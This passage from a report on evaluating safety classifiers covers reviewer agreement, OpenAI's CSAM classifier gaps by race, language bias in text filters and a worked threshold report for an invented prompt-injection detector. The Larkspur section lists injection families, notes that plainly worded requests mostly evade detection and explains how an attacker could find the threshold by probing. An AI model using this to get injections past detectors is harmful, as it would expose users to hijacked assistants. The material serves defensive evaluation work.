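They agree on 950 conversations, or 95%. But most conversations are plainly harmless, so two reviewers who labelled at random would also agree often. Reviewer A calls 6% harmful and reviewer B 7%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.06 × 0.07 + 0.94 × 0.93, or 87.8%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

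kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.950 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) = 0.59.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

The disagreement between reviewers in the table also limits what can be concluded from a monitor's measured rates. A monitor that copied reviewer B exactly would detect 40 of the 60 conversations that reviewer A called harmful, a detection rate of 67%, with a false positive rate of 3.2%. If reviewer B is as competent as reviewer A, it would be unreasonable to call that monitor poor. Self-assessment's 78% could be close to the best possible or well below it, depending on how often two careful reviewers would agree on the same conversations.

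A random sample of 1,000 conversations from live traffic might contain no harmful ones. The operator should therefore have two reviewers label each conversation in a sample drawn mostly from flagged conversations and those just below the threshold, then weight the results by how common each group is in live traffic. A third reviewer can settle disagreements, but the operator should keep the original labels because the final label alone does not show how uncertain the case was.

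Some evaluations avoid the problem by leaving out the disputed cases. CeSIA's comparison used 990 direct prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful, and excluded the borderline third from its overall score. That makes the score easier to interpret, but a monitor probably flags many borderline conversations, so it is hard to estimate reviewers' workload from the score.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing begins, and scoring the user's request separately from the model's response. Separate scores can remove some disagreements between reviewers. One reviewer may judge the request and call a conversation harmful because the user asked for malware, while another may judge the response and call it harmless because the model refused. The operator needs both scores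 to decide whether to investigate the user or fix the model.

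## OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier and its error rates by group

Platforms that let people upload or generate images also run monitors with review queues, partly to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for this purpose with a model card, a document that describes a model's intended use, performance and limitations. The *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) reports results by the race, sex and age of the children in the images. The classifier detected a far smaller share of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children than of those tagged with other races.

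### New images and human review

A platform can compare uploads with digital fingerprints of abusive images that investigators have already verified, but this does not find new images. A classifier can flag images that nobody has reported, because it estimates from visual features how likely an image is to be abusive. OpenAI's classifier also has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

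A high score justifies reviewing an image but does not prove abuse. OpenAI gives free access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, which makes free safety software, connected its review tool to the classifier at launch.

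NCMEC also helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on images from past cases, under controlled access. Most developers cannot build such a test collection themselves, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI tested photographs and AI-generated images but has not yet tested video.

### Fewer flags for about the same number found

OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on a fixed collection of labelled images, and online, on real uploads. ROOST notes that precision can differ greatly between the two settings. The main reason is probably that abusive images are much rarer among real uploads than in a test collection.

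In the evaluation on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This is the same result in another form. If the old tool flagged N images with precision P, both tools find NP abusive images, and

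new precision = NP / 0.52N = 1.92P.

Total flags fall by 48%, but wrong flags fall by more because the number of correct flags hardly changes. If 20% of the old tool's flags were correct, then 800 of every 1,000 were wrong. The new tool would raise 520 flags instead of 1,000, and 320 of them would be wrong, which is 60% fewer wrong flags.

The comparison doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools missed. The new tool may also find different images from the old one, so detection could improve for some children and get worse for others while the total stays the same. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that the images came from ChatGPT and that results may differ on other services.

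Three early users reported results of their own, which measure different things:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to one particular penalty |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Detection rate for one category |

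Even if the first two figures were both precision at the same threshold, the classifier could have the same error rates on both services. Precision depends on the base rate, and a base rate about eight times as high at fal would account for the difference. A new customer therefore can't predict its reviewers' workload from either figure.

### Detection rates by race

*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The signal therefore missed about 38.7% of the abusive images tagged as Black, which is 2.5 to 4 times the miss rate of 9.7% to 15.5% for the other groups. ROOST adds that performance was also weaker on images of the youngest children.

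Rodriguez and colleagues quote the detection rates without group sizes, confidence intervals or false positive rates. The group size matters because a rate of 61.3% could come from very different amounts of evidence:

| Abusive images in the group | Detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 19 | 44% to 76% |
| 150 | 92 | 53% to 69% |
| 1,000 | 613 | 58% to 64% |

Even with 31 images, the interval stays below 84.5%, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap if the other groups were larger. But with so few images, the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 points to more than 40.

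These intervals assume the images are independent, but images from one case probably resemble one another, as repeated attempts by one person do in a fingerprint test. A tester should therefore report the number of cases as well as the number of images.

### What could cause the gap

Face recognition testers call a gap in error rates between groups at one threshold a differential outcome. It can have several causes. The classifier may give lower scores to all images of one group, including harmless ones, or it may be worse at telling that group's abusive images from its harmless ones.

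Suppose that harmless images in most groups have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a threshold of 3.09 gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. Abusive images in these groups average 4.24, so the classifier detects 87.5% of them. In the remaining group, abusive images average 3.38, which gives a detection rate of 61.3%. The group's false positive rate depends on its harmless images:

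| In the group with lower detection | False positive rate at the shared threshold | False positive rate if a lower threshold raised detection to 87.5% |
|---|---|---|
| All images score lower | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| Only abusive images score lower | 0.1% | 1.3% |

If all of the group's images score lower, a lower threshold for the group would bring both of its error rates in line with everyone else's. If only its abusive images score lower, that threshold would produce 13 times as many false positives, and the remedy is a better classifier, perhaps trained on more varied data. Detection rates are the same in both cases, so readers need each group's false positive rate to tell them apart.

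The groups' test images may also differ in ways other than race. Suppose the classifier detects 92% of ordinary abusive images and 50% of difficult ones, regardless of race. A group in which 10% of the images are difficult would have a detection rate of about 88%. The rate would fall to 61.3% only if 73% of the images were difficult. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap. OpenAI could check this by comparing detection rates across races within the same age band and level of image quality.

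The race tags are estimates too. Poor light, for example, may make an image both harder to classify and easier to tag wrongly. Rodriguez and colleagues object that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. Skin tone might be more informative. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had asked for error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region.

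### The cost of a lower threshold for everyone

An organisation that uses the classifier could lower the threshold until it detects 87.5% of abusive images in the worst-served group. If only abusive images score lower in that group, the invented score distributions above give these results:

| Threshold | Detection, worst-served group | Detection, other groups | Wrong flags per million uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
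| 3.09 | 61.3% | 87.5% | 1,000 |
| 2.23 | 87.5% | 97.8% | 13,000 |

Detection improves for every group, so the gap shrinks from 26 points to 10 but does not close. If a million uploads include 100 abusive images, 15 of them from the worst-served group, the number of abusive images found rises from about 84 to 96. Reviewers would have to open nearly 1,000 harmless images for each additional abusive one found. Some organisations might accept that, given what a missed image can mean for a child, but many could not provide enough reviewers. Each wrong flag also exposes someone's private picture to a stranger.

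If replacing OpenAI's older tool cut an organisation's queue from 1,000 flags a day to 520, the organisation could lower the threshold until the queue was back to 1,000 and find more abusive images with the same staff. OpenAI's estimate is for the case where the number found stays about the same and the workload falls.

Setting a separate threshold for each race would require another classifier to guess the child's race, which raises the same objections as in face recognition. More practically, François and colleagues suggest that a team can use the results to send more of the kinds of image its classifier handles badly to human reviewers, or to add other safeguards.

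### Praise and criticism

Rodriguez and colleagues call the publication rare in a field with little transparency, and praise its detail on the trade-off between precision and detection. But they consider the low detection rate for images tagged as Black a serious concern. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed. They want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement.

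The praise comes partly from people with a stake in the launch, since François co-wrote the article and is the founding president of ROOST. But the article does not play down the gap, and its main argument for publication is sound. There are fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, and their developers do not publish comparable results. A customer who rejected OpenAI's classifier because of its 61.3% rate might choose one whose unpublished rate is lower.

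François and colleagues had predicted that developers would hesitate to publish first, because nobody wants to release imperfect results without competitors' results for comparison. They propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC hold a secure test collection, run developers' models on it and return results by group. NIST already tests face recognition in much the same way. François and colleagues also address the objection that publishing weaknesses helps offenders, arguing that offenders find weaknesses anyway and that safety should not depend on secrecy alone.

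Rodriguez and colleagues expect openness to make classifiers fairer, as they say it has elsewhere in image recognition. NIST's public tests of face recognition only partly support this, because the ratios of error rates between groups have not reliably shrunk.

### Groups for text classifiers

A text classifier usually has no information about the writer's race, age or job, but testers can still group messages by language, dialect, topic or the writer's role in the events described. Topic can stand in for profession. For example, Shire and Kim's main injection detector wrongly flagged prompts about security far more often than ordinary ones, so people who work in security would get many more false alarms than other users.

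In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users for fraud, bullying and other harms. The vendor had not published a false positive rate. The test used 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations, about half of them harmful. Tuzhykov counted a message or conversation as flagged if the service recommended action on it.

| Language | Detection rate (95% interval) | False positive rate (95% interval) |
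|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% (86.1% to 90.7%) | 1.3% (0.7% to 2.4%) |
| Ukrainian, written for the test | 92.6% (87.8% to 95.6%) | 4.3% (2.1% to 8.7%) |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 94.1% (88.3% to 97.1%) | 0.8% (0.1% to 4.6%) |
| Surzhyk | 97.9% (89.1% to 99.6%) | 0% (0% to 7.6%) |

The translations allow the fairest comparison, because the content is the same in both languages. Of 238 pairs, the service got seven wrong only in English and four wrong only in Ukrainian, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testers cannot make matched pairs like these for real photographs of children.

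The service produced more false positives on the original Ukrainian messages than on the English ones. All seven Ukrainian false positives closely followed the wording of a harmful message. The service flagged 7 of 36 harmless messages of this kind in Ukrainian and 3 of 111 in English. The Surzhyk result is too imprecise to show that the service produces fewer false positives in Surzhyk than in the other languages.

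The writer's role affected detection much more than language did. Across all languages, the service detected 95.1% of messages from perpetrators, 89.9% of victims' accounts of continuing harm and 63.6% of reports by third parties asking for help. An average over all harmful messages would hide the lower rate for third parties. Tuzhykov sent the reports without the optional settings that the service offers for them, so customers who use those settings may get better results.

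For English messages about gambling, the service's risk scores separated harmful from harmless cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but it missed 14.4% of the harmful ones because its rule for recommending action was too strict. A lower threshold on the same scores would have caught every harmful case in that test without adding a false positive.

ImproveIT Solutions, a software company, commissioned the study. Language models wrote all the messages, and detection fell to 19 of 28 on harmful English messages from a model not used for the main test data. The rates in the table may therefore be too high for messages from real people.

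### Larger differences between languages

Language had a much greater effect in tests of general language models as phishing detectors. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares false positive rates on 170 legitimate emails in English with the average for Bangla, Chinese and Hindi translations:

| Model | English | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
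| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

Claude's false-positive rate rose tenfold and Grok's less than twofold, but the increases in percentage points were similar (21.7 and 19.2). Claude's English rate is based on only four false positives, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. In Bangla, Claude flagged 30.6% of legitimate emails, and its precision was 14.8%, down from 66.7% in English. With nine phishing emails per language, these figures imply that Claude caught eight in English and all nine in Bangla, so a test that reported only detection would have made it look slightly better in Bangla.

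These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The translation itself may also have contributed, since awkward wording can make a legitimate email look like a scam.

Another weakness of translated tests is that they apply the same rules everywhere. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is instead a benchmark for 13 language settings, based on local regulations and with examples written directly in each language. Language models labeled the examples, and human annotators agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time on average. A difference of a few points between two languages could therefore come from the labels rather than the classifier.

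The language of an operator's written policy can also affect a classifier's scores. In tests described in Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), classifiers that judged answers against a policy scored them differently depending on whether the policy was in English or Farsi.

Sample sizes are easy to publish alongside such results. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), which covers a tool that finds personal information in text, lists the number of examples next to the precision and detection rate for each language in its main multilingual tests.

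### Dialect and the people who label it

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech collections labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The people who labelled the training data tended to rate the dialect as more toxic, and the classifiers learned to do the same.

A tester who relies on such labels can also miss the error, because a classifier that repeats the annotators' mistakes looks more accurate than it is. The same is true of a misuse monitor that copies the mistakes of its reference classifier. To find the error, the tester needs labels from people who know the dialect.

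Similar problems persist in newer systems. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were on average 4% less accurate on African American Language than on White Mainstream English. Reward models do not block messages, so this is only indirect evidence about safety filters. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites more direct evidence that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text resembling African American Language.

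### Thresholds by language

A separate threshold for each language is easier to justify than one for each race. The operator can usually identify the language from the message and set the threshold using harmless messages in that language. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the operator would need about 3,000 harmless messages per language to expect 30 false positives. Collecting them would be quick for common languages and slow for rare ones.

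However, an attacker can choose which language to write in, much as an impostor could claim to belong to the group with the most lenient face recognition threshold. If the classifier separates harmful from harmless messages poorly in one language, a threshold that holds the false positive rate at 1% may miss most attacks in that language, and attackers can translate their requests into it. The operator therefore has to measure the detection rate in each language at that language's threshold, and decide which threshold applies to messages that mix two languages.

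## A threshold report worked through for an injection detector

After setting a threshold and measuring its errors, an operator still has to record both in a form that other people can check. This section uses the example of Larkspur, an invented injection detector that screens email for an AI assistant. The companies that use it and all the figures are also invented.

The assistant reads incoming email for a total of 500 employees at a law firm, a clinic and a software company, and it can send replies. Goehausen and Sousa use a similar assistant as their example of an injection target. The employees each receive about 100 emails per working day, so together they receive about 1,000,000 a month. Larkspur gives every email a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above the threshold, the assistant skips the email and shows the employee a notice.

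### Two candidate thresholds

In September 2026, the operator scored 20,000 harmless emails and 500 attacks, and considered two thresholds:

| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | Harmless emails held per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0% | 10% | one a day |
| 0.90 | 0.2% | 25% | one a week |

The operator could choose a threshold by capping the false positive rate. A cap of 0.5% allows one wrongly held email per employee every two working days, and only the threshold of 0.90 meets it. Both thresholds would meet a cap of 1%, and the operator would then choose 0.70 because it misses fewer attacks. Goehausen and Sousa use 1%, which they call a deployment choice. They say operators report that users start to ignore or bypass a detector when its false positive rate exceeds roughly 1%.

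### The detection cost function

The operator could instead choose the threshold with the lower expected cost. NIST has tested speaker recognition since 1996, asking systems to decide whether a given person is speaking in a recording. A NIST plan from 1999 already combined the two kinds of error in a detection cost function. This is the average cost from the section on misuse monitors, with M for a miss, C for a false positive and b for the base rate:

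expected cost per email = M × miss rate × b + C × false positive rate × (1 − b).

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, and one email in 10,000 is an attack. With the cost of one false positive as the unit, a million emails cost:

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Cost of misses | Cost of false positives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.90 | 25 | 25,000 | 2,000 | 27,000 |

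The lower threshold is cheaper, although it breaks the 0.5% cap.

These totals are hard to compare across services, so NIST (2024), in the plan for its latest speaker evaluation, divides the cost by that of the best system that ignores its input. Such a system either passes everything or flags everything. For Larkspur, passing every email would cost 100,000 and holding every email 999,900, so the operator divides by 100,000. When passing everything is the cheaper of the two, the formula simplifies to

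normalised cost = miss rate + β × false positive rate, where β = (C/M) × (1 − b)/b.

Here β is 10, so the normalised cost is 0.20 at a threshold of 0.70 and 0.27 at 0.90. With a cost above 1, the companies would be better off without the detector.

NIST sets the costs of a miss and a false positive to 1, uses base rates of 1% and 0.5%, which make β 99 and 199, and averages the two results. With β at 99, Larkspur's threshold of 0.70 would have a normalised cost of 1.09, which is worse than using no detector. The same detector can still be useful when a miss costs much more than a false positive.

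### When the choice changes

The cheaper threshold depends on the assumed base rate and cost of a miss. Each cell gives the total cost per million emails at 0.70, then at 0.90:

| Base rate | A miss costs 200 | A miss costs 1,000 | A miss costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,200 / 2,500 | 11,000 / 4,500 | 15,000 / 14,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12,000 / 7,000 | 20,000 / 27,000 | 60,000 / 127,000 |
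| 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 / 52,000 | 110,000 / 252,000 | 510,000 / 1,252,000 |

The threshold of 0.90 is cheaper in four of the nine cases and 0.70 in the other five.

These inputs are guesses. The operator doesn't know how many injections attackers will send, and the harm from one could range from a silly reply to a leaked contract. NIST also chooses its values rather than measuring them. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) lists updated cost parameters among that year's new features.

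The operator can respond by reporting a range, as in the table, and by stating where the choice changes. Moving from 0.90 to 0.70 prevents 15% of attacks from getting through and adds 0.8 percentage points to the false positive rate. The two thresholds cost the same when

M × b × 0.15 = C × (1 − b) × 0.008, so Mb / (C(1 − b)) = 0.053.

Only the product of M and b matters, and that product is the average harm per email if nothing stopped the attacks. For a million emails, the break-even point is a total harm equal to that of about 53,000 false positives. If a false positive wastes $2 of an employee's time, that is about $107,000 a month. A manager may be able to judge whether unblocked attacks would cost more than that without knowing how many there are or how much harm each one does.

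Setting a cap still involves a guess about how much harm attacks would do. An operator who prefers 0.90 to 0.70 is acting as if attacks would do less than $107,000 of harm a month, but that assumption is hidden, so nobody can dispute it.

### Minimum and actual cost

The operator chose a threshold of 0.70, which had a slightly lower cost on the September data than any other threshold, and tested it in October on 20,000 new harmless emails and 500 new attacks. The harmless emails scored higher than those in September, partly because staff at the software company had started emailing each other prompts for a new AI product.

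| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.7% | 7% | 0.340 |
| 0.70 | 1.7% | 10% | 0.270 |
| 0.80 | 0.9% | 14% | 0.230 |
| 0.85 | 0.45% | 17% | 0.215 |
| 0.90 | 0.3% | 25% | 0.280 |

Martin and colleagues compared two points on their DET curves, and the operator can do the same here. The threshold set in advance gives the actual cost, 0.270, and the best threshold on the same data gives the minimum cost, 0.215. The difference of 0.055 is due to the badly set threshold, and for a million emails it equals the cost of 5,500 false positives. The remaining 0.215 comes from attacks and harmless emails with overlapping scores, and only a better detector can reduce it. The minimum is slightly optimistic because the tester uses the correct labels to find it.

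NIST can compute the actual cost without asking developers for a threshold, because it tells them what their scores have to mean. Each score must be a log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of

how likely this input is if the person is present / how likely it is if the person is absent.

For email, "attack" and "harmless" take the place of "present" and "absent". As with Fable's classifiers, the operator should flag an email when a miss has the higher expected cost:

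M × b × likelihood if attack > C × (1 − b) × likelihood if harmless.

Dividing both sides shows that the likelihood ratio has to exceed β, so the threshold is log(β). With β at 10, it would be 2.3. If the base rate fell to 1 in 100,000, β would be 100 and the threshold 4.6, and the operator could raise the threshold without collecting any data. Larkspur's scores are not log-likelihood ratios, so the operator has to find a new threshold from labelled emails whenever the costs change.

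On the October data, a threshold of 0.85 has the lowest cost and meets the 0.5% cap, so the operator moved to it. The operator then collected a third set in November to get a fair estimate of the error rates.

### The finished report

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector and threshold | Larkspur 2.3 holds emails that score above 0.85; threshold fixed on 2 November 2026 |
| Unit of decision | One email, with quoted messages and the text of attachments |
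| Calibration set | 20,000 harmless emails and 500 attacks, October 2026 |
| Test set | 20,000 harmless emails from 400 mailboxes, 9 to 20 November 2026; 50 malicious instructions, each planted in ten emails |
| Labels | Two people read the 300 highest-scoring emails and removed real attacks |
| Realized false positive rate | 96 of 20,000, or 0.48% (95% interval 0.36% to 0.63%) |
| Detection rate | 415 of 500, or 83% |
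| Worst attack family | Plainly worded requests, 15 of 60, or 25% |
| Normalised cost, β = 10 | Actual 0.218, minimum 0.212 |
| Unscreened traffic | 0.4% of emails reached the assistant without a score after a timeout |
| Action on a flag | The assistant skips the email; the employee can release it, but the assistant then cannot send anything until the employee approves |
| Retest | After a new version, company, language or attack family; if the weekly share of emails held leaves the range 0.4% to 0.6%; if more than 1% go unscored; otherwise every six months |

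The interval for the false positive rate accounts for similarity between emails in the same mailbox. With 50 emails per mailbox and a correlation of 0.02, the 20,000 emails provide about as much information as 10,100 independent ones. Even if all of them were independent, the interval would be 0.39% to 0.59%, which extends above the cap. The operator therefore cannot claim with confidence that the true rate is below the cap, although the measured rate is.

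The overall detection rate of 83% depends on how many attacks of each family the tester included:

| Attack family | Instructions | Attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the assistant to ignore its instructions | 15 | 150 | 147 (98%) |
| Imitates a system message | 10 | 100 | 93 (93%) |
| Hides the text from the human reader | 10 | 100 | 88 (88%) |
| Encodes or translates the instruction | 9 | 90 | 72 (80%) |
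| Makes a plainly worded request | 6 | 60 | 15 (25%) |

An attacker who used only plainly worded requests would get 75% of them past the detector. The normalised cost would then be 0.80, close to the cost of having no detector. The 25% detection rate is uncertain because it comes from only six instructions. If attacks with the same instruction have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 attacks give only as much information as about 11 independent ones, and the true detection rate could be anywhere from 8% to 55%. Testing more instructions would narrow that range far more than planting the same six in more emails.

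The operator also needs the results by company and language:

| Group | Harmless emails held | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 22 of 8,000 (0.28%) | 167 of 200 (84%) |
| Clinic | 21 of 7,000 (0.30%) | 146 of 175 (83%) |
| Software company | 53 of 5,000 (1.06%) | 102 of 125 (82%) |
| English | 66 of 15,000 (0.44%) | 322 of 380 (85%) |
| German | 20 of 4,000 (0.50%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
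| Polish | 10 of 1,000 (1.00%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The software company's false positive rate is twice the cap, which the average doesn't show. The company probably needs its own threshold, and the operator would then have to measure detection again at that threshold. The Polish results come from too few emails to support a firm conclusion, so the next test should include more Polish emails.

NIST calculates the cost separately for each group of trials and then averages the groups with equal weight, so that large groups don't hide the results of small ones. Its audio test has eight groups, defined by the speaker's gender and by whether the two recordings match in language and in type of source. By the same method, the three companies' costs of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.29 average 0.226, slightly more than the pooled 0.218. For this situation, ISO/IEC suggests plotting a DET curve for each group and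 drawing lines between the points that share a threshold. A long line means that the same threshold produces very different error rates in the two groups.

The last table gives the flags to expect from a million emails:

| Base rate | Emails held | Real attacks among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,625 | 830 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,883 | 83 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,808 | 8 | 0.2% |

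At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, each employee would see about ten notices a month, and about two a year would be for real attacks. Employees might soon release held emails without reading them, much as Claude Code's users approved nearly every permission request. If they released half of the held attacks, the assistant would read 58.5% of all attacks instead of 17%. So the assistant can't send anything after a release until the employee approves, and the operator should also count how many released emails turn out to be attacks.

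Emails that time out before they are scored pose a similar problem. If attacks time out as often as other emails, the overall detection rate falls only from 83% to 82.7%. But an attacker who found that very long emails cause timeouts could avoid the detector every time. The operator could hold every email that times out, but the share of harmless emails held would then rise from 0.48% to about 0.88%, well above the cap. Making the detector faster would be better than holding these emails or letting them through.

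### What ISO/IEC and NIST ask for

ISO/IEC's standard for biometric tests requires many of the same entries:

| Entry in the Larkspur report | Status in the ISO/IEC standard |
|---|---|
| System and threshold | Required, with the recommended threshold if it differs from the one tested |
| Size, date and population of the test | Required |
| Both error rates | Required, over the range of thresholds tested |
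| Interval | The tester must estimate the uncertainty, but reporting it is optional |
| Unscreened traffic | Required as the failure-to-acquire rate, or a statement that the rate is unknown |
| Results by group | Described as useful |
| Overall cost | Allowed if it reflects the costs of errors and the tester explains the calculation |
| Detection by attack family | Out of scope |
| Base rates, precision, action on a flag, retest rules | Not among the required details |

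The rule on failure to acquire would be especially useful for safety classifiers, because an operator who had to write "share of unscreened traffic: unknown" would have a reason to measure it. Optional reporting of uncertainty is harder to defend, since the tester has to calculate it anyway and the reader needs it to judge whether 0.48% meets a cap of 0.5%. The standard also leaves costs and benefits to other kinds of testing, so it cannot supply every entry the form needs. ISO/IEC has marked the 2021 edition for revision.

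Recent guidance on AI evaluation has a different focus. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by March 2026 on a draft about benchmarks for language models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft calls for evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors, which goes further than ISO/IEC's optional entry. An international guide from July, NAAIMES (2026), excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results from its scope.

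*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST paper by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), uses regression models to estimate how difficult each test item is and where the variation in results comes from. A similar model of the 500 attacks in the Larkspur report could estimate how much detection depends on the planted instruction and how much on the email around it. The operator would then know whether to collect more instructions or more emails, and would no longer have to assume a correlation of 0.5.

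NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) covers a much wider range of systems, including ordinary machine learning classifiers. It describes four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own aims. An operator could use it to plan a test like Larkspur's, but two operators who tailored their tests to different aims might not produce comparable results. A fixed form makes comparison easier, though some of its entries matter little to a particular service.

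### Publishing the threshold

Goehausen and Sousa publish their detector's threshold so that others can audit the operating point. An operator might worry that publishing it helps attackers. No published experiment seems to have tested this, but it probably depends on what else the attacker has.

Keeping the threshold of 0.85 secret adds little protection. The number is useless to someone who cannot obtain Larkspur's scores, and an attacker who has a copy of the detector and can see how the assistant reacts to an email can find the threshold by testing. This attacker can send an email that scores 0.50 and, if the assistant replies, try one that scores 0.75. Each email halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so ten emails locate it to within 0.001.

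The threshold is most useful to an attacker who has a copy of the detector but can't see how the deployed system reacts. Rewording an instruction to lower its score may also make the assistant less likely to follow it. An attacker who knows the threshold can stop rewording once the score is just below 0.85, while one who doesn't has to lower the score further and may weaken the attack. This advantage is limited, and it disappears if rewording doesn't weaken the attack.

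The results by attack family are more dangerous to publish than the threshold. An attacker could learn from them to use plainly worded requests, even without a copy of the detector. The operator could publish the worst family's detection rate without naming the family, so that customers learn that one kind of attack usually succeeds. Attackers might still identify it, but only by trial and error.

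An auditor can receive what the public version leaves out:

| | Public version | Auditor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Date and direction of each change | Exact value and full history |
| Error rates | All rates, with counts and intervals | Score and label of every test email |
| Attack families | Rate for each, with the worst one unnamed | Names and full text of the attacks |
| Unscreened traffic | Share of emails | Causes and logs |

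With the scores and labels, the auditor can recalculate the error rates at every threshold and check whether the operator chose one that makes the detector look better. ISO/IEC's rules on record keeping recommend saving scores and decisions, and require enough information for an audit trail. If a tester corrects a mistake, the records should show both the original data and the correction. Emails are private, so the auditor may have to read them on the companies' own computers or work from scores and labels alone.

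The operator can also prove that it did not change the threshold after seeing the results. Before the test, it publishes a hash of a file containing the version, threshold and date. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise anyone could calculate the hash for each of the thousand or so likely thresholds and see which one matches. After the test, the auditor receives the file and checks that it produces the published hash.

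Outside testing on secret data would give customers more assurance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which NIST tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with large models that process images and text. A similar programme for injection detectors could confirm Larkspur's error rates at its submitted threshold without publishing the threshold or the attacks.

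Rules for public documentation will have to define how much such secrecy is allowed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, welcomed exemptions for security, privacy and proprietary information in an outline of NIST's planned documentation standard. In July 2026, NIST published a fuller draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). Exempting the exact threshold would do customers little harm if they still received the error rates.
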